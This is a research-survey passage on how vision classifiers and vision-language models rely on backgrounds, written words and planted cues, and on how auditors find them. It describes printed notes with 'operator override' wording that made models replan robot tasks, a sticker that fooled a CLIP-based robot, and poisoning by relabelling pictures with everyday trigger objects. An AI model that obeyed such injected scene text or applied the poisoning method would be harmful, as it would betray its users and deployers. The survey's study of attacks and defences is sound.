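For some larger ResNets, ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which the linear theory does not explain. Wang, Pan and Wang examined when this can happen in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026). They trained a linear classifier on ordinary data, used it to perturb the data, trained a second classifier on the perturbed data, and tested the second classifier on data where the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. They found that ℓ∞ perturbations can help if the misleading cue is only moderately reliable, but if it is very reliable, they help only when the real cue is easier to separate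 into classes.

A rough calculation shows why. In this setup, the attack moves every cue by ε towards the wrong label. Suppose the animal's shape averages 1 unit on the correct side, while the ground is 1 unit on the correct side in 75% of pictures and 1 unit on the wrong side in the rest, for an average of only 0.5 units on the correct side. An ε of 0.25 removes a quarter of the shape's average but half of the ground's, so relying more on the shape should help the second classifier.

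If the ground is right 95% of the time, its average is 0.9. The attack removes 28% of that, about the same proportion as for the shape, so the shape's advantage almost disappears. The advantage returns if the shape is 2 units from the boundary, because the attack then removes only an eighth of that distance. These averages leave out the spread of the data, which the actual theory includes.

Wang and colleagues confirmed their results on synthetic data, including with standard adversarial training, where the perturbations change at every step. Their findings may explain the ℓ∞ networks' mixed results, since real backgrounds vary in how reliably they indicate the label. Testing this would require photographs in which researchers control that reliability.

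*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) extends training on perturbed images to counterfactuals, which are versions of an image changed just enough to alter the model's prediction. One of its examples is a landbird from the Waterbirds dataset that a model classifies as a waterbird because there is water behind it.

### Background cues can help under attack

A network may even resist small perturbations better because it uses the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tinted CIFAR-10 pictures by raising all the values in one colour channel by 0.25, making most pictures from five classes redder and most from the other five greener. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack. This gain was up to four times the gain on unperturbed pictures.

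The reason may be the size of the tint, which is about eight times as large as a perturbation of 8/255, the strongest ℓ∞ setting in the team's tests of adversarial training. An adversary with that limit can weaken the tint but not reverse it, so the network still has one cue that the attack can't make misleading.

The team found the same pattern with real backgrounds. They trained and tested one set of networks on ImageNet-9 objects with backgrounds from the same class, and another set on objects with random backgrounds. Same-class backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and the gain was nearly always larger under adversarial attack.

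This advantage depends on the test pictures keeping the usual link between background and label. An engineer who uses ordinary test pictures to choose the model with the best accuracy under small perturbations may choose one that relies more on the background. An adversary who can change the scene would then fool it more easily.

### When the classifier ignores a change that matters

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same label when the correct one has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this excessive invariance (*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2018). On MNIST and ImageNet, they could change the content that determines the class of almost any image without altering the network's internal activations or, as a result, the label it assigns. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not require a network to use everything relevant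 to the label.

A classifier that identifies animals by the ground they stand on makes two mistakes. It changes its answer when a cow moves from grass to sand, and it keeps its answer when a camel replaces the cow on the grass. Swapping the background reveals only the first mistake. Finding the second requires keeping the background and replacing the object, as Bombari and Mondelli did.

Training against small perturbations can make excessive invariance worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the true label but not the model's answer. Some of these changes were within the size limit the training was meant to cover. The training pushes the model to give the same answer throughout that range, which is wrong wherever a change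 of that size can turn one object into another.

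## Vision-language models in unexpected scenes and with written words

Conversational vision-language models don't have to pick from a list of labels, so researchers can ask them "Is there a sheep in the image?" to test whether the scene misleads them. A model that relies too much on the scene will tend to miss a sheep in an office and report one in an empty pasture.

### The same picture with a different question

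In the ORIC study, Li and colleagues started from POPE, an older set of yes-or-no questions about COCO photographs. They took 25 questions with the correct answer "yes" and 25 with "no", and changed the object each question asked about while keeping the picture and the correct answer the same. For a baseball field, they asked about a vehicle instead of a baseball bat. The vehicle was also in the picture, but it doesn't fit the scene as the bat does. For a rural picture with a cow, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck, because a sheep was also absent but would be less surprising there.

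They measured performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For "yes" answers, precision is the share that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes". The team calculated F1 separately for "yes" and "no" and averaged the two, so a model that guesses scores about 50. The last two columns of the table show scores on all of POPE and on ORIC-Bench, a set of 2,000 questions that the team generated automatically to produce the same kind of clash.

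| Model | 50 original questions | 50 changed questions | POPE | ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 60.8 | 88.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.0 | 58.3 | 88.0 | 79.6 |
| InternVL3-9B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 88.7 | 76.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 96.0 | 58.0 | 87.0 | 74.8 |

With only 50 questions, a score of 30 correct answers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so scores near 60 are hard to tell from guessing. The F1 score of 58.0 for InternVL3-9B must be an error, because the paper gives the model's accuracy as 56%, and an F1 averaged in this way can't exceed accuracy when half the correct answers are "yes".

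The drop may partly reflect visual difficulty. Li and colleagues rule this out because the pictures are the same, but the questions are about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or less visible than a bat. The 50 questions also exaggerate the effect, because the original ones were easier than POPE as a whole and the changed ones, which the team chose by hand, were harder than ORIC-Bench. The same four models lost 8 to 12 points between the two large sets, compared with 38 to 40 on the 50 questions.

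The hand-picked questions are probably harder because of something other than a stronger clash with the scene, perhaps the size of the objects. The team used CLIP to score how well each object's name matched the picture. For the same pictures, the absent objects that the automatic method chose matched better than the hand-picked ones (24.3 against 22.9), and the present objects from the two methods matched about equally badly.

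### Missing a present object and reporting an absent one

ORIC-Bench has 1,000 questions about present objects and 1,000 about absent ones. The team chose the objects in two ways:

- Present objects came from the smaller half of the kinds of object in each picture. The team gave GPT-5 the names of the larger ones, without the picture, and asked whether the smaller object was there. They used objects for which GPT-5 answered "no".
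- For absent objects, the team found the most similar other picture, according to CLIP, and scored how well the name of each absent object matched it. They used the names with the highest scores.

The team checked 300 questions by hand and found errors in 2%. They judged the clash with the scene to be only borderline in another 42%.

Both kinds of error fit the earlier log-odds account. Suppose a blurry patch is 3-to-1 evidence for a vehicle, but the baseball field around it is 10-to-1 evidence against one. The odds are then 10 to 3 in favour of "no", and the model misses the vehicle. Now suppose a patch in a pasture is 3-to-1 evidence against a sheep, but the pasture is 10-to-1 evidence for one. The odds are then 10 to 3 in favour of "yes", and the model reports a sheep that isn't there.

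Models differ in which error they make more often:

| Model | Present objects it reported | Absent objects it denied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 81.7% | 68.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 91.7% | 55.1% |

The paper reports that GPT-5 correctly answered "no" for 88.6% of absent objects, but its overall accuracy and share of "yes" answers both imply 86.6%. GPT-5's errors were mostly missed objects, while Grounding DINO, an object detector, mostly reported objects that weren't there. The test may also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because the objects present are ones that GPT-5 itself did not predict. Its score, one point below that of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, is therefore weak evidence about which model handles strange scenes better.

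To measure the effect of each selection method, the team replaced the selected objects with random ones. GPT-5 detected 81.5% of the random present objects and 71.9% of the unexpected ones. It correctly classified as absent 96.1% of the random absent objects and 84.5% of the plausible ones. For all four vision-language models in this comparison, accuracy was 11 to 17 points lower on plausible absent objects than on random ones. For Grounding DINO, it was 32 points lower.

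The result for absent objects is better evidence that the scene matters, because those errors can't be explained by the object being too small to see. However, objects that suit a scene often resemble something in it. A model that reports a sheep in a picture of a cow may have mistaken the cow for a sheep rather than inferred a sheep from the pasture.

Li and colleagues also examined questions that the three best models got wrong under all four wordings. They conclude that the scene as a whole misleads models more than individual companion objects do, because 23 to 25 errors per model involved the whole scene. The paper describes 100 errors per model, but its counts add up to only 50, so these were about half of the errors counted. About half of the questions in the manual check also involved the whole scene. The counts therefore show only that the benchmark contains more of these questions,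 not that they are harder.

### Small objects or unexpected ones

The main problem with the questions about present objects is that the selection method favours small ones. Li and colleagues compared recall on POPE and ORIC-Bench for objects of similar size:

| Size of object | Share of POPE | Share of ORIC-Bench | GPT-5's recall on POPE | GPT-5's recall on ORIC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 27.6% | 44.8% | 78.2% | 67.9% |
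| Medium | 34.9% | 41.2% | 88.5% | 71.7% |
| Large | 37.4% | 14.0% | 94.3% | 84.3% |

Recall fell in every row of the table, and the team concludes that the clash with the scene, rather than object size, is the main cause of the errors. The table allows a rough check. If GPT-5 had kept its POPE recall for each size, the larger share of small objects in ORIC-Bench would have lowered its average recall from about 88% to 85%. Its actual average on ORIC-Bench was about 72%, so the different mix of sizes explains about 3 of the 16 points lost. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it explains about 3 of 14.

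This calculation underestimates the effect of size if objects in ORIC-Bench are also smaller within each row. That is likely, because the method always picks from the smaller half of the objects in a picture, and one medium object can have up to 16 times the area of another. Smaller objects may also be partly hidden more often. Unexpected objects seem harder to recognise, but this evidence doesn't reliably show how much harder.

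The team also trained Qwen3-VL-8B further on 600 similar questions about other pictures, rewarding each correct answer. Its F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from questions about absent objects. The model correctly said that 89.8% of these were absent, up from 84.7%, while its recall for present objects rose by only 1.4 points. Asking the model to reason step by step before this training had not helped. The training also raised its score on 200 questions from another benchmark, AMBER, from 87.5 to 90.5, but hardly changed its result on visual illusions. Yang, Lee and colleagues built SpuriVerse (2025), a benchmark to test whether vision-language models can generalise beyond the spurious correlations they have seen.

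### Tests with several pictures

In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested misleading scenes and hard-to-see objects separately. Their benchmark, MIOH, contains 3,484 questions about sets of pictures, such as whether any of them shows a zebra. For one group of questions, they looked for pictures that contain the things usually found with an object but not the object itself, such as a kitchen without a frying pan. For another, they looked for objects that were present but small or partly hidden.

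When asked whether an object was present in a picture, 29 models averaged 62.4% accuracy on easy pictures, 51.9% on misleading scenes and 51.5% on small or hidden objects. GPT-5 scored about 91% on the easy pictures, about 3 points lower on misleading scenes (88.6%) and about 13 points lower on small or hidden objects (78.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on both difficult groups, at 81.5% and 80.7%.

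GPT-5's result is a reason for caution about ORIC-Bench, where objects that don't fit the scene also tend to be small. But the two groups in MIOH contain different questions, and the scenes may not be as misleading as the objects are hard to see. MIOH also requires models to consider several pictures at once, which has nothing to do with scenery. Average accuracy fell to 30.0% when there were more pictures to consider, and models did better when Min and colleagues asked about each picture separately and combined the answers.

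Combining pictures is also the main difficulty in Common-O, a benchmark that Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) introduced in *What's in Common?*. A model sees two new pictures, each with three to seven objects, and must pick out every object that appears in both. Models were good at recognising objects in a single picture, but the best, GPT-4o, gave a fully correct answer to only 35% of the questions about two pictures.

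The 35% is less surprising given that one wrong choice makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges each of ten candidate objects correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right in only 35% of cases. On a harder set with 8 to 16 objects per picture, no model in the results table, which omits GPT-4o, scored above about 1%.

Common-O provides little evidence about misleading surroundings. Ross and colleagues placed the objects arbitrarily, so most scenes don't strongly suggest what else should be there. Models tended to do worse when the shared objects were similar to each other. Ross and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the models may be relying on which objects appeared together in training, but similar objects are also easier to confuse.

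The strongest models in the ORIC, MIOH and Common-O studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. These scores may not apply to the newer models released since.

### Why a written word can act as a label

In a typographic attack, an adversary uses a written word as a cue for whatever label they want. For example, to get a classifier to output "toaster", they can write "toaster" on a piece of paper instead of finding a scene that suggests toasters or computing a pattern.

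In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. For example, CLIP would classify an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, credit Goh and colleagues with describing the problem first.

CLIP's training explains why the word counts as evidence. CLIP has one network for images and one for texts, and training adjusts both so that an image is similar to its own caption and dissimilar to the captions of other images. Let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and caption j in a batch of n pairs. The loss for the images is

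L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)]

where τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. A matching loss does the same for the captions. As with the loss for ordinary classifiers, no term separates the pixels of an object from the pixels of its surroundings, or of a word. If a photograph shows a jar with "honey" printed on it, the caption probably mentions honey too, so a network that responds to the lettering can lower the loss. Reading is often useful, just as grass is useful for recognising cows.

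When someone uses CLIP as a classifier, both the object's appearance and any word written in the picture affect how similar the image is to each label's sentence, and the two can favor different labels. Iranmanesh and Liu cite work that traced the word's effect to a small set of components in the later layers of CLIP's image network, which pass information about written text into the final summary of the picture. They also report that SigLIP, a successor trained with a different loss, is still vulnerable, so the problem doesn't depend on CLIP's exact loss.

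SCAM, a 2025 benchmark by Westerhoff and colleagues, measured the effect with real handwritten notes. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language models. The drop ranged from less than 3 points to more than 66, depending on the model. SCAM also showed that adding words to an image file has much the same effect as photographing handwritten ones, which makes such attacks easy to study.

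Two defences change CLIP itself. *Defense-Prefix* (2023) adds a learned token before each label's name, and *Dyslexify* (2025) switches off the components that carry the written text, without retraining the model. Iranmanesh and Liu write that both reduce the errors but don't eliminate them.

### A household robot picks up a sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu tested how a wrong label can affect a robot in a simulated home. The robot had to find an object, pick it up, and carry it to a given place. CLIP compared a cropped picture of each object the robot detected with the name of the goal. If the similarity was above 0.28, the robot marked the object as its goal on a three-dimensional map. Without an attack, real goals scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25.

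The adversary printed the name of the robot's target object, such as "cup", on a sticker and put it on a surface along the robot's route. Of 1,199 available tasks, the researchers used the 59 in which the robot normally either succeeded or failed only when putting the object down, so that they could attribute new errors to the sticker. The attack worked in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%).

In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of a partly covered sticker. These three cases come closest to an adversarial background, because the knife was unchanged but the cropped picture included the word behind it, and CLIP gave the knife the goal's label. Similarly, in the colour test by Fan and colleagues, a model gave a digit the colour of its surroundings.

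The robot sometimes detected the sticker early, explored for several seconds, and then returned to pick it up, because it relied on the label in its map and did not check again. It delivered the wrong item in seven cases. In the other 33, it carried the item to the destination but failed to put it down, which had also happened with the right object.

The researchers measured the success rate on a system they had modified. HomeRobot, the software they used, normally recognises objects with a detector that they say is not vulnerable to written words. They added CLIP to represent other robots that depend on similar models. They also fooled EmbCLIP, a navigation system built by others, but give no success rate for it.

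Iranmanesh and Liu stress that they did not control the viewing angle, but they placed the stickers where the robot would see them clearly, and closer to its starting point than the real goal was. They report no test with a blank sticker or an unrelated word, which would show more directly how much the word contributed. The simulation lets the robot pick up anything within reach without modelling the physics of the grip.

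The researchers proposed three safeguards but tested none. The robot could confirm a label from several angles, treat any crop containing text as suspicious, or classify the object again just before grasping it. The last may not help much, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked up the object, so a second look would probably produce the same wrong label.

### When a model follows a written instruction

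The sticker made the system mistake a piece of paper for a cup. A written sentence can also change what a model does even when it recognises every object correctly. Researchers call this prompt injection. The model treats text in the scene as if it were an instruction from the user.

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan how a robot should put a fruit into the blue basket. Each attack picture also contained one of 20 printed notes. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each followed the note in more than a quarter of the trials, while Qwen3-VL-32B did so in one in twenty.

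Notes that looked like labels, such as "Default fruit basket", never worked. The most effective notes were worded as if they had some authority, such as an "operator override" to use only the green basket. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had not simply misread the scene. The researchers tested only the plans and did not have a robot carry them out.

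They also tested three defences. The table shows how often each model did what the note said:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to the model to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text before the model sees the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

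None of the defences made the models worse at the sorting task, which doesn't require reading. But a robot that has to find the right medicine needs to read labels, and covering all text would prevent that. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that their defences could impair such tasks, but did not measure by how much.

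## Finding the cues a model relies on, including planted ones

Covering all text protects a robot only if its makers already know that written words can mislead it. For most cues, nobody has that knowledge in advance. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model before an adversary does, has four main ways to look for them:

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | A model and a picture | The parts of the picture that most influenced the answer |
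| Masking or swapping test | A model, many pictures and a suspected cue | How often the answer changes when the cue appears or disappears |
| Generated counterfactual | A model, a picture, a different label and an image generator | A similar picture to which the model gives the different label |
| Automated search | A model and a large set of pictures | A list of things that the model associates with a label |

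### Heat maps and the husky experiment

Some heat maps show the derivative of a label's score with respect to each pixel, which requires access to the model's parameters. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's answers. LIME divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of patches, and records the probability f(z) that the classifier gives a label for each altered picture z. It then fits a simple sum g, with one weight per patch, by minimising

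Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

The factor π(z) gives more importance to altered pictures that are close to the original. Suppose the probability of "wolf" is 0.9 for the original picture, 0.3 with the snow greyed out, 0.8 with the animal greyed out and 0.2 with both greyed out. The snow gets a weight of 0.6 and the animal 0.1, so the map highlights the snow.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such maps help people notice a bad classifier. They deliberately trained one on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

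The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered the same questions about the classifier before and after seeing the pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
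| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may come from seeing the pictures a second time, since no control group looked at them twice without explanations. Snow is also an easy cue to guess, and almost half of the students guessed it without help.

Heat maps show where the evidence is but not what it consists of. A highlighted patch of snow could matter for its colour, texture or brightness. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that LIME can't explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the cue isn't in any one patch.

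### Explanations when the cue is unknown

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a harder test. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to other pictures and calculated

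score = P(the network answers with the cue's class after the addition | it gave another answer before)

A network counted as relying on the cue if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if the score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

The team then measured how similar the heat maps were to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with a score of 1 meaning identical. The table covers four common ways of making heat maps, all applied to pictures with the tag.

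| Type of heat map | Hand X-rays, network uses the tag | Hand X-rays, sound network | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it, and for the dogs the two cases looked almost the same. An auditor who saw such a map could easily conclude that a sound network relied on the tag. For the blurred background, all four types of map were unreliable even when the team knew what to look for.

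An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may only have pictures without it, and maps of those pictures can't highlight it. On such pictures, three of the four types of map looked quite different for the two networks, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. But an auditor usually has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and the difference doesn't show that a tag is the cause.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who had not been warned about misleading cues, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. Among those who had been warned, the median fell below the midpoint, to 2, with TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a label. It stayed at 3 with the other two kinds.

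The students in the husky experiment weren't warned either, so prior knowledge alone can't explain why they did better. They had more training than many of the 200 participants, only about half of whom had ever trained a model. The students also saw pictures in which the cue was visible and had caused mistakes. The two studies suggest that heat maps help an informed person confirm a visible cue but are a poor way to discover one. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

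### Swapping tests and generated pictures

The score that Adebayo and colleagues used to check their networks is a swapping test. Like the benchmarks that swap backgrounds, it directly measures how much a cue affects the model's answer. Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the cue first. Poor editing can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to the cue, so Xiao and colleagues compared objects pasted onto matching backgrounds with objects pasted onto random ones.

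Auditors can use generated counterfactuals to find a cue without first guessing what it is. *DeCoDEx* (2024) describes how this works for medical images. A diffusion model redraws the image so that it still looks like the same picture but the classifier gives it a different, chosen label. If the classifier relies on a misleading cue, its gradient steers the diffusion model towards that cue. For example, to change a landbird's label to "waterbird", the diffusion model might leave the bird alone and paint water behind it, which would show the auditor that the classifier uses water.

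The generator can reveal only cues it can draw, and it may change several things at once. *DeCoDEx* treats the generator's tendency to change misleading cues as a fault, because doctors want to see changes related to the disease. It adds a detector that steers the generator away from changing the unwanted cue, which again requires knowing the cue.

Generators can also produce test pictures of a known cue. In *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that a picture from Spurious ImageNet, a collection of pictures of misleading cues, may mislead one classifier but not another, so an audit of one model can't replace an audit of another. After they fine-tuned a generator on examples from the collection, it produced pictures that misled different classifiers more consistently.

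### Searching a model's internal concepts

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) train a second network to break a vision transformer's internal activity down into thousands of concepts, such as "wheels" or "graffiti". People name each concept by looking at the pictures that activate it most. The second network's weights show how strongly one concept affects another. For each label, they look for concepts that have a strong effect but are rarely active in pictures of the labelled object.

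In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the search found that graffiti was a cue for freight cars and bird feeders were a cue for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had found both links with human help. To test how strong such links are in general, the team switched off the ten concepts most strongly connected to each of 50 classes. Average accuracy fell from 70% to 44%. Switching off ten random concepts lowered it only to 66%.

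Two examples don't show how often the search succeeds. The method also wouldn't count grass behind cows as a misleading cue, because it classes any concept that is both common and influential as "causal", and grass appears in most pictures of cows. The team combined pictures from three collections to avoid the bias of any one of them, but cows probably stand on grass in all three. The method is therefore better suited to finding cues that are common in the training data but rare elsewhere.

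### SPELUNKA

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search from the outside instead. Their method audits how a vision-language model ranks pictures for a written query, such as "person", in four steps:

1. A captioning model describes every picture in a collection.
2. A language model extracts short phrases from the captions, such as "smiling" or "brick wall", and an algorithm merges phrases with the same meaning.
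3. The model under audit ranks the pictures by how well they match the query.
4. For each phrase e, the method calculates the difference Δ(e) = share of top-ranked pictures with e − share of all pictures with e.

The method reports a phrase if repeated resampling of the pictures shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It usually also requires the difference to be at least five percentage points.

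The captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioner mentions e in a share α of the pictures that contain it and in a share β of those that don't, the expected difference is

Δ(observed) = (α − β) · Δ(true)

A captioner that mentions 60% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 10% of other pictures would halve the difference without changing its direction. The formula assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked pictures as for the rest. If the captioner detects smiles more easily in close-ups, and the model ranks close-ups higher, the method could report a nonexistent link with smiling.

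In one test, the team turned half of a set of television pictures grey and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 pictures was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries, and SPELUNKA ranked greyness as the strongest association. In another test, the model AIMv2 ranked pictures of faces for the query "person". The phrase "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common among the top pictures than in the whole set, and "smiling" was 12.3 points more common. Across several models, 14 of 15 such differences went in the same direction in a second collection of faces, so they are unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

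Parent and colleagues also tested how well the phrases predict which pictures a CLIP model ranks in the top 5%. With 16 phrases, the average AUROC was 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a random top picture gets a higher predicted score than a random other picture, so chance is 0.5. On pictures of jewellery, SPELUNKA scored 0.93 and the best of four adapted rival methods scored 0.80. With only two phrases, however, SPELUNKA scored 0.56, below three of its rivals. A high score shows that the phrases are closely related to the query, but a person still has to decide which associations are harmful, since some are legitimate, such as "bracelet" predicting a high rank for "jewellery".

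There is little evidence that the method can identify backgrounds a model relies on. On Waterbirds, it extracted words such as "ocean" and "forest", which shows that the captions mention the scenery but not that a model relies on it. The same comparison could presumably work for a classifier if an auditor ranked pictures by the classifier's score for a label, but Parent and colleagues tested only searches. The method also misses anything a captioner wouldn't mention, such as traces of file compression.

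### How few examples create a cue

All these searches are more likely to find common cues than rare ones. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied cues that almost never appear in the training data. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or faint noise, to a few training pictures of one class and left the labels correct. The training sets contained 50,000 or 60,000 pictures of digits, clothes, or animals and vehicles. They then added the pattern to test pictures and counted how often the model's predicted probability for that class rose by more than 0.1.

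For the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered pictures were enough to clearly raise this count. This may be because, under the log-odds formula, a pattern that appears three times with one label and never with another is unlimited evidence for that label, at least in the training data. Small local patterns generally had weaker effects. It also took more altered pictures to cause mistakes than to shift probabilities, and accuracy on test pictures with the pattern began to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered pictures.

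The team repeated the experiment with real surroundings, such as autumn scenery or water. They removed one kind of scenery from the training data, then put back a few pictures that showed it with a single class of object. In five of nine trials, ten such pictures among tens of thousands significantly changed how often the network labeled other objects in that scenery as that class. The other four trials showed no significant effect.

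### Everyday objects as triggers

An adversary who can alter the training data can plant a cue. Researchers call the result a backdoor and the planted cue its trigger. The model works normally unless the trigger appears, in which case it gives the label the adversary chose.

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, showed that existing collections contain pictures suitable for planting a backdoor. They mapped which objects appear together in ImageNet and in Open Images, whose labels name several objects per picture. They looked for objects that often accompany many other classes, such as jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences. To use jeans as a trigger, an adversary takes the pictures in which jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles or umbrellas and gives them all the same wrong label, and doesn't have to edit any pixels. After the model is trained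 on these pictures, a person in jeans next to a guitar can activate the backdoor.

On Open Images, with about a fifth of the training pictures relabelled, the networks gave the planted label to 68% of the pictures that contained the trigger. Their accuracy on pictures without the trigger was 72%, compared with 79% for networks trained without a backdoor. When the team also used classes that often appear together, both results were worse for the adversary. The networks gave the planted label to 63% of pictures with the trigger, and their accuracy on pictures without it was 58%.

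Four existing defences did badly. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, identified the planted label in 16% of the networks. Two others found fewer than 10% of the relabelled pictures on average. The fourth, Spectral Signatures, found 65% of them, but deleting the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the backdoor's success by only 4% on average.

### What an auditor can and can't see

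Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal a rare cue or distinguish two rules that disagree on only a few test pictures. A trigger that appears in one picture in a thousand can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, all the networks scored between 97.6% and 98.3% on ordinary digits.

A test set split off from poisoned data is even less useful. It also contains the adversary's wrong labels, so when the trigger makes the network give one of those labels, the answer is scored as correct. An auditor could see the 7-point loss that Wenger and colleagues measured by testing on clean pictures, but only if they knew the same network's score without the backdoor.

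Ordinary tests miss natural cues such as grass as well as planted triggers, but natural cues are easier to find by other means. People can guess them, and they appear in many pictures, so a search that counts associations has plenty of examples. A planted trigger may not appear in any of the auditor's pictures, and a search may miss it even if it appears in a few. SPELUNKA, for instance, ignores phrases that occur fewer than ten times in the collection.

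Access to the training data helps an auditor find some planted cues. An auditor looking through the data of Wenger and colleagues would notice guitars with the wrong label. Checking labels would not expose the cues in the data of Yang and colleagues, because the labels there were correct. Without the data, an auditor could add many everyday objects to test pictures, one at a time, and look for an object that makes the model give the same label to pictures from several unrelated classes.

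Such a result would not prove that anyone planted the cue. Yang and colleagues mention a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier became more likely to label any picture with a pink background "Tony Blair", although no one had planted the cue.

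## Making classifiers less dependent on surroundings

Once an auditor knows that a classifier relies on grass or pink backgrounds, engineers can try to remove that reliance. They can change the training pictures, change the training objective, repair the trained network, or add a check that runs while the classifier is in use.

### Swapping backgrounds during training

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on pictures whose backgrounds don't predict the label. In the cow and camel example, grass no longer helps tell the animals apart if half of each animal's pictures show the other's usual ground. Xiao and colleagues did something similar with ImageNet-9 by training a network on objects with backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. On new pictures of this kind, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original pictures. When every object had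 a background from the next class on the list, it was 22.3 points more accurate. The second gain is probably larger because those backgrounds always come from the wrong class, while a random background sometimes matches the object.

The network scored 15% when given only a background, close to the 11% expected from guessing. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that contained the object. But it did worse than the ordinary network on the original pictures. Some of that loss must come from ignoring helpful backgrounds, and some may come from training on pasted pictures and testing on unedited ones.

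Swapping backgrounds requires knowing where the object is in every training picture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* describes a method, AutoBackSwap, that needs this information for only a few hundred pictures:

1. People divide each of these pictures into a grid and mark the squares that contain the object. A small network learns from their marks and locates the object in all the other pictures.
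2. A second network removes each object and fills the hole with plausible scenery.
3. During training, the program resizes, shifts and rotates each object and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background.

The researchers tested AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds after removing all 240 training pictures of birds on the unusual background. Every remaining landbird was on land and every remaining waterbird was on water, so a classifier could fit the labels equally well by learning the scenery or the birds. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, while AutoBackSwap reached about 92%. The next best method reached 79.1%, although it used an exact outline of every bird. AutoBackSwap can succeed here because the marks on 287 pictures show which part of the picture the label refers to, which the labels alone do not.

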